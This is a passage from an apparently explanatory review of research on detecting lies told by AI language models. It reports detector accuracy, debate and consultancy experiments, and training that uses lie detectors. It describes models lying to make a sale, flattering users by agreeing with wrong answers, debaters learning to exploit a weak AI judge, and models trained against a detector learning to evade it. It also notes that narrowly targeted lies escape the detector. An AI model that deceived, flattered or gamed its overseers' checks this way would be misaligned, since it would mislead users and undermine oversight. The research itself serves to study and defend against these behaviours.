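| GPT-3.5, lying to achieve a goal, such as selling a sickly breed of dog | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

Performance fell as the lies became less like the ones the detector had learned from. An AUC of 0.76 means that, given one lie and one honest answer, the detector would pick out the lie about 76% of the time. The wording formula in *RogueAI* picked out the guilty agent at nearly the same rate. The detector did worse than chance on answers that flatter the user. Its AUC on those answers rose to 0.74 when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its final answer alone, but outsiders can't always see those probabilities.

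The detector also seems to respond partly to the model's inclination to keep lying. Its verdicts correlated closely with how often the model lied in later answers (r between 0.84 and 0.96). It can therefore wrongly flag a model that has been told to lie but hasn't yet, and miss one that lies once and is honest afterwards. An AI that lies only about a single sensitive matter would be harder to catch. In the sales and similar scenarios, the simple factual questions helped little (AUC 0.53) because the models kept answering them correctly.

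A user also can't work out from a high AUC where to set the cut-off between lies and true answers. One cut-off would have worked almost perfectly in many of the experiments, but some needed a different one, which the researchers could set only because they already knew which answers were lies.

### Told to lie or trained to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, the models lied because somebody told them to or gave them a part to play. Candussio and colleagues gave the guilty agent permission to deceive. The AI advisers in the debate experiments had instructions to defend an assigned answer, and Carro and colleagues also had to instruct them to argue consistently, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues did train some models to lie, but on short dialogues in which one speaker always gave false answers, so nothing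 in that training pushed the models to learn what convinces people.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing a model that has learned to persuade, although they selected its most persuasive drafts instead of training it. As the arguments became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. The selection helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer than for the right one, perhaps because the model's training had already made it good at defending the truth. Human judges were also more accurate when stronger models debated than when weaker ones did.

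Experiments that train debaters have given mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models by having them debate copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI model as the judge and found that accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. That experiment doesn't show whether human judges would have noticed the exploitation.

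Using a lie detector during training can also backfire. Cundy and Gleave (2025), cited by Candussio and colleagues, found that it can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test their detector on lies that arise as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers would particularly need help catching these lies, which nobody would have asked for and which they might not know to look for.
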